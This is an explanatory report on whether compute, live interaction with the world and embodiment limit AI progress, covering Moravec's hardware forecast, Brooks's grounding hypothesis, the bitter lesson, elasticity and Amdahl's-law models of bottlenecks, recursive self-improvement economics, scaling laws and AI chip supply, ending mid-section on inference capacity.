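# Compute, Real-World Interaction and Embodiment as Limits on AI Progress

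## The claim, its terms and its origins

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the early 2010s, and forecasters disagree about what sets the pace. Many name two inputs. One is compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. The other is live interaction with the world, meaning chances to act, see what happens and learn from it. On this view, anyone predicting when AI will match or pass human ability should watch the supply of chips, robots and laboratories.

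The view runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

- The compute claim: the amount of compute limits how capable models become.
- The learning claim: without live interaction there are things that models cannot learn.
- The access claim: a model may know what to do and still achieve little, because it lacks hands, laboratories or permission to use other people's systems.

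Suppose a model trained only on published papers designs a good drug. It learned the skill without running an experiment, so the learning claim is false for drug design. But somebody still has to make the compound, give it to patients and wait for the results, so the access claim is true. A household robot can be in the opposite position if it has two working arms and access to a kitchen but can't chop an onion. More compute might or might not help in either case.

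Reed (2026) gives a strong statement of the learning claim in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed disputes the expectation that once AI can do AI research, superintelligence (AI far better than people in every field) will soon follow inside the data centre. Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that for most work the written record describes the task without containing it. Code is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For other work, training on text is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example does not help where the relevant examples do not exist, and a simulation cannot supply, for instance, preferences that customers have yet to reveal. Reed admits that part of this is a guess, and treats the compute claim as a separate position that other people hold.

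### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict text. In training, the computer runs a passage through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real one more likely. It repeats this many times. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026).

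According to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, developers mostly added more text from the web until about 2023. They then began to select the text carefully and to divide the work into pretraining, which gives a model general understanding, and post-training, which shapes how it behaves. Much post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. For instance, a model might try to repair a faulty program and earn reward when the program passes its tests. This is already a feedback loop, in which a learner acts, observes the result and changes its behaviour. However, the setting is usually built for the purpose. Reed reports that Mechanize, a company that makes such settings, describes each as a week of one engineer's work on one observed failure.

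This report distinguishes three kinds of compute. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Experiment compute is what a lab uses to test research ideas, excluding final training runs and serving users. Inference compute is what it uses to run a trained model. A lab can move many of its chips from one use to another, so serving more users leaves fewer chips for research unless the lab buys or rents more.

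In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax; Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese companies. For OpenAI in 2024, that meant roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic training data and for models that were never released. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Epoch AI, the research group behind these figures, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. A shortage of chips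 can therefore slow a lab in ways other than limiting the size of its largest model.

Developers also get more capability from a given amount of compute as methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Optimists point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4 with a fraction of the compute. Reed is less impressed, and follows other analysts in crediting most such gains to better data and only a small part to better algorithms. If that is right, some of the apparent savings in compute come from progress on the inputs that the learning claim is about.

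### Interaction, grounding and embodiment

A real-world interface is any channel through which an AI system acts on the world and observes the result. It can be a robot, a laboratory, a computer the system operates, or a human who carries out instructions. A system doesn't need a body to interact with the world. A program that trades shares does so by placing an order, observing how the price changes and then placing another.

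Grounding is a link between symbols or internal states and the things they stand for. An image-recognition system that ties the word "cup" to thousands of photographs of cups has some grounding, though it has never acted on anything. Embodiment requires more, namely a physical body with sensors and the means to act, and learning through that body. A factory arm that repeats a fixed program has a body but does not learn through it.

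Some writers use "embodied" much more loosely. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) apply it to anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it, including an intelligent router that adapts to traffic on a telephone or data network. They also consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems learn almost entirely from how users respond. This broad definition makes it easier to defend the thesis that general intelligence needs embodiment, but the thesis then requires little more than interaction and is no longer a reason to build robots.

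### Moravec's forecast from hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early proponent of the compute claim. In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs that judged depth from pairs of images, and the mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. The compute claim went against the orthodoxy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the missing theory would take about two Newtons and three Einsteins.

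Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put a number on the shortage. The unit is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The calculation begins with the retina, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a comparable job. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So the retina is worth

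1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina, the whole brain's computing power is equivalent to 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The argument depends mostly on that "if", which Moravec tried to check using chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, and took Kasparov's close match with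 Deep Blue as support for the estimate. The check is weak because no independent evidence fixes the fraction at a thirtieth, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

The estimate also depends on very good software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate one. The figure applies to efficient programs that reproduce what assemblies of about a thousand neurons accomplish, and a person or a learning process has to find those programs. Because the figure is a speed, it describes the compute needed for inference, not the total calculation needed to train such a mind. Moravec expected that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would process large training sets and that makers would copy the results into each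 robot.

Moravec set the date by estimating when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s. This date depends more on the rate of hardware progress than on the details of the retina. Individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, which left a gap of 200,000-fold, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Those rates would close the gap in about 2033, 2024 and 2016, respectively. A tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the 2024 date by only five years.

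In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) argued from the history of AI that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and research groups bought ever cheaper machines. AI made little progress during that period. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. In 1996 a program called EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for sixty years.

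The timing fits, though many other things changed after 1990. In an exchange published with the paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998) debated what the theory implied. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked whether funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, as they could if progress really depended on the power of the typical researcher's machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the hardware argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which compared several estimates of the brain's processing power and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

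### Brooks and the physical grounding hypothesis

The idea that a thinking machine should have a body is older than the field of AI. In 1948 Alan Turing described building a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels as probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but set it aside as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a brain more or less without a body could do in games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, traces much of the early direction of AI to that list.

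Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to return to the route Turing had passed over. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argues against the symbol system hypothesis, the view that intelligence consists of operating on symbols whose meaning does not matter to the reasoning. In a classic exercise of the time, a program used a description of boxes, bananas and what was above what to work out how a monkey could reach the bananas. Brooks points out that this description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. The right symbols depend on the task, and in the exercise a human had chosen them beforehand.

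Brooks offered the physical grounding hypothesis in its place, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and the means to act. Typed input and output do not count as grounding. A robot built this way has little need for an internal map or description because, as Brooks put it, "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, though the robot must sense it appropriately and often enough.

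Herbert, one of the robots in Brooks's laboratory, wandered round offices collecting empty soda cans. It had no central plan, and its behaviour modules did not send each other messages. When the can-finding module had lined the robot up with a can, the wheels stopped; the arm's module detected this and extended the arm. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Such robots needed little compute. The whole control program for two others, Tom and Jerry, fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

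Brooks argues from evolution that sensing and acting are the hard part of intelligence. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and the first fish and vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form are 2.5 million years old by Brooks's reckoning, and writing is less than 5,000. Brooks infers that language and reason must be fairly simple once creatures can move about and react to their surroundings, because developing those abilities took nearly all of evolutionary time. Brooks considers the alternative that symbols were the key invention, since progress became so fast after them, and replies that robots built on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a fair assessment of robots in 1990, but the evolutionary argument is weaker. Evolution was not directed at producing reasoning, so the time it took is a poor measure of how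 hard reasoning is to engineer. Engineers can also start from what people have already written down, which evolution could not.

Brooks acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together or how to automate the design of new ones, and that both camps were relying on hope when they spoke of general intelligence. Since people still designed the behaviours by hand, the hypothesis was mainly about what the builders of a robot need. According to the learning claim, which applies the same idea to training, the world contains information that no prepared description has. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, predicts that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, however much investors spend on training them.

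### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the later case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Moravec had asked how much compute a mind requires, while Sutton asks which methods can make use of it. He argues that general methods win in the long run, by a large margin. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps only for a while. Eventually someone overtakes them with search (working through possible moves or answers) or learning, the two techniques that keep improving as compute grows.

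Sutton draws the pattern from four fields. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

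In all four fields, though, compute also had material to work on. Programs could generate practice games of chess and Go from the rules, limited only by compute, and researchers could collect recordings for speech and images for vision. The scaling hypothesis, the best-known later version of the idea, makes this requirement explicit by holding that simple learning algorithms become intelligent when they run at sufficient scale on diverse experience. Potter cites an estimate that the datasets used to train language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Compute and data thus grew together, which makes it hard to tell from those years which of them caused the progress. Sutton ends his essay by asking for agents that can discover things as people do, an idea he and David Silver later developed in *Era of Experience*.

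Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computing power slowly floods, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. The state of AI in late 2026 looks much like this picture. AI proves famous theorems, while robots are still learning ordinary manual work. The gap is narrowing, and general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in the robot-control ranking in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It is less clear that more compute alone will close the gap. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the makers of a warehouse robot blame a lack of data.

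## How to test whether an input limits progress

A limiting input is one whose shortage keeps output down even when the other inputs grow. For example, if robots are limited by data rather than compute, ten times as many chips will improve them only slightly. Economists have a standard way to make such claims exact, and it works for researchers, robots and laboratory time as well as for chips.

### Elasticity and substitution

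The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more compute gives a lab 0.5% more research progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how to estimate it from what companies buy. When the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay, a lab that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1, in which case compute's share of the budget grows as its price falls, and complements if σ is below 1, in which case its share shrinks.

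Compute and research labour could be substitutes or complements. Labour can substitute for compute when researchers design experiments carefully and so need fewer of them. But if every idea must eventually pass a large and expensive test, adding researchers without adding compute only leaves more ideas waiting to be tested.

The usual formula for combining two inputs is the constant-elasticity production function:

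Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research progress, L is research labour (by people or by AI), K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ. "Constant" means that σ stays the same however scarce either input becomes. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1−a).

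Suppose a lab has one unit of each input, with equal weights, so Y is 1. Its research labour then grows tenfold while its compute stays fixed.

- At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8.
- At σ = 1, Y = √10 = 3.2.
- At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and Y = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² = 4.3.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| ×10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| ×100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
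| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, output has a ceiling of 2 because the term 0.5/L shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving 1/0.5. Before the expansion, 1% more labour raises output by 0.5% whatever σ is. After it, another 1% raises output by 0.09% at σ = 0.5, still 0.5% at σ = 1, and 0.76% at σ = 2. So measuring the elasticity of output with respect to labour today cannot show on its own whether output has a ceiling.

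The ceiling on progress is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for AI research with equal weights and fixed compute. The fastest possible progress is 2 times today's pace at ρ = −1, 4 times at −0.5, 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1. The last two values of ρ correspond to σ = 0.83 and σ = 0.91, which few data sets could distinguish. A high ceiling also has little effect at first. At σ = 0.83, tenfold labour still gives 2.8 times the progress, compared with 3.2 times if there were no ceiling.

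### Amdahl's law

With σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that run on several processors at once. Suppose that people can make a fraction p of a project s times faster and can do nothing about the rest. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its old time, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.5 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, as in the worked example. If half of a project's time is fixed, the whole project can at most double in speed. Even a small fixed share limits the speed-up. Making 99% of a job 100 times faster makes the whole job only about 50 times faster, because the remaining 1% then takes up about half of the total time.

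Speeding up one part of a project also increases the benefit of speeding up the rest. At the start, doubling the speed of the slow half would make the project 1.3 times as fast. Once the other half runs ten times faster, the slow half takes up 91% of the project's time, and doubling its speed would make the project 1.8 times as fast.

The law's predictions are only as accurate as the estimate of p. According to *AI's most important number has never been measured*, the published estimates of how much knowledge work must stay human come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and none measures the minimum human time the work requires. A researcher may spend half the week waiting for experiments because waiting has little downside today. If the rest of the job took no time, the same researcher would probably redesign the experiments.

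People can also move to the part of the work that limits progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks at unlimited speed, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Twice as many people can then work on each remaining task, which raises the ceiling in this model from 2 to 4. The extra people help only if they speed up the remaining tasks, and they would not make an experiment finish sooner.

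Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. A team that does ten times as much analysis alongside the same number of experiments has done 5.5 times as much work by the old measure. Whether that means 5.5 times as much progress still depends on σ, because it depends on how much the extra analysis is worth without extra experiments.

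### When progress feeds back into research

So far research labour has come from outside the AI systems themselves. When AI does some of the research, better AI means more research labour, which produces still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this loop accelerates progress.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency through two loops. In one, the algorithms that researchers already have affect how fast they find new ones. Existing ideas can help, but the easiest improvements go first. In the other, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum of the loops. Holding human labour and compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

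(improvements to existing efficiency) + (capability to efficiency) × (improvements to capability) > 1,

where each bracket is the elasticity of the first quantity with respect to the second. The threshold is 1 because acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate. If algorithmic efficiency doubles and the yearly improvement also doubles, the growth rate is unchanged and growth is exponential. If the yearly improvement less than doubles, the growth rate falls and the process fizzles out.

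Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticities are 0.6 for existing efficiency, 0.5 for capability with respect to efficiency and 0.6 for improvements with respect to capability. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%. If capability had twice as strong an effect on improvements, the total would be 1.2, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 15%. Because this calculation holds the stock of chips fixed, that would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress by improving software alone. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that the real total is probably still below 1.

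A total above 1 today can later fall below 1. Suppose capability works by adding research labour, and labour and compute combine as in the worked example with σ = 0.5. Once research labour has grown tenfold, its elasticity has dropped from 0.5 to 0.09. The loop through capability weakens in proportion, from 0.6 to about 0.11, and the total falls from 1.2 to 0.71. If σ is below 1, that loop disappears in the long run, so the acceleration lasts only if the other loop exceeds 1 by itself. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

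Progress can also stall when AI improves only some of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes whose compute use adds up, so its efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If the two start out equally efficient and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. However much that one process improves, the system's efficiency can never more than double, as under Amdahl's law. They call the result a growth spurt, which can also end when a process reaches a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

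Tadepalli derives a related condition by splitting AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed supply of compute has to cover more tasks if only capability does. Whichever improves more slowly therefore sets the long-run pace.

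These conditions leave out the money that better AI brings in through revenue and investment, which pays for the chips and data used to improve AI further. When several inputs accumulate this way, adding up the loops for algorithmic efficiency is not enough, so Cunningham and colleagues use a fuller calculation. Progress can therefore accelerate even if software alone could not sustain the acceleration, but only as fast as companies can build chips and data centres.

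### Let one input grow alone

The most direct test is to increase one input, leave the others unchanged and measure output. Historical changes sometimes approximate this test. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones calls such tasks weak links.

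This rules out the idea that computing power can easily replace everything else, but it doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. If σ is 1 and computing has a weight of 5%, a 100-million-fold increase in computing would multiply output by only 2.5, although output could still grow without limit. Jones and Tonetti's model of automation assumes that σ between tasks is below 1, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. In a summary of this work, Balsinde (2026) reports that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%. That result depends heavily on the assumption about σ, so it illustrates weak links but isn't independent evidence for them.

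Inputs often grow together, as compute and training data did in the 2010s, but an experiment could separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Few organisations could afford to do this at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

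But doubling is too small a change to settle the question. In the worked example, twice the labour raises output by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, and a manager's guess is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two. Statistical estimates have the same weakness. Forethought points out that they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The formula is popular because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

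The length of the test also affects the result. A lab that suddenly gets ten times the research labour will at first use it badly, so a test that lasts a few months will make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, according to Forethought, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs.

### Look at what people pay

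If an input is scarce and useful, people should be willing to pay a lot for more of it. Under standard assumptions, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which is the percentage increase in progress from 1% more of that input. Suppose a lab spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on staff. Adding 1% more compute costs twice as much as adding 1% more staff, so it should also bring twice as much progress. Otherwise the lab could do better by moving money from one to the other. If 1% more of both inputs gives 1% more progress, the elasticities must therefore be about 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff. Ho and Whitfill use 0.67 for compute at a leading AI lab, based on a guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending.

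Like any elasticity, this figure describes a small change from where the lab is now. At the start of the worked example, the lab would spend equally on labour and compute whether σ was 0.5 or 2. To learn σ, an economist has to see how the mix of inputs changes with their relative prices, and even then cause and effect are hard to separate. For instance, a promising research idea makes labs want more chips and more researchers, which can raise the prices of both. The result can also depend on how the input is defined. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on whether they counted raw compute or the number of experiments close in size to the largest models.

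A price can also be a poor guide to value. Nvidia's huge share of the AI chip market may weaken the usual link between rental prices and the cost of owning chips, although Whitfill and Wu cite a comparison by Epoch AI in which the two were fairly similar. If a lab cannot buy as many chips as it wants at the going price, that price understates what one more chip is worth to the lab. Spending also reflects managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Some inputs, such as permission to use another company's systems, have no market price.

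An accurate average over a whole economy can still hide a bottleneck. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* responds to an argument that abundant remote work could greatly increase output if it easily replaces on-site work. It replies that today's aggregate σ cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. For example, many bank customers have switched from branches to websites, which makes remote work look like a good substitute, but remote work cannot lay the bricks of a house.

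### Look for idle inputs

When one input is short, the others often sit idle. Chips left unused because nobody has written the next experiment suggest a shortage of researchers, while researchers who spend days in a queue for chips suggest a shortage of compute. This evidence is easy to collect and doesn't require estimating σ.

Idle chips may be spare capacity that a company keeps for busy periods, or they may be idle because the company lacks something that neither researchers nor compute can supply, such as electricity or data. If the company fixes one shortage, another may soon limit progress. For example, doubling the number of chips will clear the researchers' queue, but progress may then depend on how fast people can interpret the results.

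The absence of idle inputs is even weaker evidence, because managers find other work for whatever they have too much of. In Tadepalli's model, all researchers and chips are always busy, yet a shortage of one input can still hold research back. Suppose a lab's AI supplies nine times as much labour as its human researchers. If AI can do at least 90% of the tasks, the lab can spread the combined labour evenly across all tasks and benefit fully from the AI. If AI can do only half the tasks, all its labour goes into that half, and each further addition helps less.

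### Compare fields that differ in one input

If two fields have similar models and similar amounts of compute, but AI advances much faster in the one with quick feedback, then feedback is a plausible explanation. This test is particularly useful for the learning claim, because nobody can remove live interaction from a whole industry as an experiment.

It is hard to find fields that differ in only one way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that what AI adds to a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose AI speeds up software design more than the search for cancer drugs. Software design may have fewer bottlenecks, or AI may just perform more of the tasks.

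Fields also borrow from one another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, which language models use but which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only language research therefore misses some of the work that contributed to progress in language models. Counting only the research done in AI labs similarly misses the academic work they build on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of the labs, so leaving them out overstates the growth in research effort and makes each doubling of effort appear to achieve less than it does.

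Comparing programming with housework shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one input. A model can test its code in seconds, while a robot has to test its dishwashing on real dishes. But models can also learn from vast amounts of finished code online, and programming doesn't require a robotic hand that can grip a wet plate.

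## How much computing power there is and how fast it can grow

Compute limits AI progress only if more of it makes models better and companies cannot get as much as they want. The evidence for the first condition comes mostly from scaling laws, and the evidence for the second comes from chip sales, building sites and company accounts.

### Scaling laws

Researchers find a scaling law by training models of different sizes, measuring how well each one predicts text it has not seen, and fitting a curve to the results. They measure prediction by the loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For language models the curve usually has the form

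L = E + k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and α (alpha) come from the fitted curve. The formula is a power law because it raises compute to a fixed power.

As an illustration, let E be 1.7, k be 1 and α be 0.15, and let the smallest model use one unit of compute.

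| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.41 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 2.20 | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 12.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 14.2% |
| Unlimited | 1.70 | 18.3% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining gap between the model and the floor. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.29, but the fourth lowers it by only 0.10. Halving the gap takes about 100 times the compute if the exponent α is 0.15, but about a million times if it is 0.05. Compute therefore has to keep multiplying for models to keep improving at a steady pace. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a 100-fold increase takes just under three years, but at 2.5-fold a year it would take five.

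The equation doesn't predict what a model can do at a given loss. Developers have consistently got better performance from more compute, power and data, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so capability does improve as loss falls. But the curve doesn't show how low the loss must be before a model can repair a large program. The curve also applies only if developers have enough suitable text for a larger model, and it describes pretraining, whereas many recent gains come from reinforcement learning and from letting models work for longer before they answer. It measures how well a model predicts data like its training data. A model could reach the lowest possible loss on text and still be unable to fold a shirt, so a scaling law for text is no evidence against the learning claim.

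### How training runs got so large

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the developer uses, times the length of the run. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, tracks the number and speed of chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The company's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, which would make the whole system about 160 times as powerful as the one used for GPT-4. The post calculates that this is growth of about 3.55-fold a year.

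Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* reports that the length of leading runs grows 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives about 5, which matches Epoch's estimate of yearly growth in training compute. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer planning one of more than about nine months would do better to start later, with newer chips and methods. Epoch expects leading developers to reach that point around 2027. Unless they then add chips faster than before, growth in training compute will fall from about 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

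Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such runs would be as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching that scale would require a further 400-fold increase. Counting from Grok 4, developers would reach it in 2029 if training compute grew 5-fold a year, in early 2030 at 3.6-fold and in 2032 at 2.5-fold.

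### The supply of chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers for its *AI Chip Sales* database from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported quarterly AI revenue, splits it among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices. Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. For example, one Google TPUv7 chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

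Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million chips of one generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025, which let Epoch check its model. Most of the estimates still have 90% ranges spanning a factor of about two, and those for Amazon's chips are the least certain. This uncertainty affects growth rates less than totals, because a percentage error that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

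Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and when Nvidia's H100 was newly on sale. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

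The 2.5-fold figure is for sales of new chips. The total stock has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that it roughly tripled in 2025. The stock is the sum of past sales, minus the few chips that owners have retired, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate too. A forecast that extends the earlier trend will then be too high.

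A leading lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the lab takes a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. If the three labs started with a quarter of the total and their combined compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years. Their growth would have to slow well before then, because Google, Meta and the Chinese companies will not give up their chips.

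Counting operations also understates how much the newest chips have improved at running models, because running models depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### The demand for model output

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people want. Epoch estimated supply by imagining one large open model, Kimi K2.6, running on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of world supply at the end of 2025.

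A model first processes the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. Arithmetic speed limits the first stage, while the second is limited by how fast the chips can read memory, because they must read all the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, for every new token. A single read can serve many users, so a company gets more output from its chips by handling requests in batches. On a rack of 72 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, output rises until about 870 people share the rack. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users slows the answers without increasing output.

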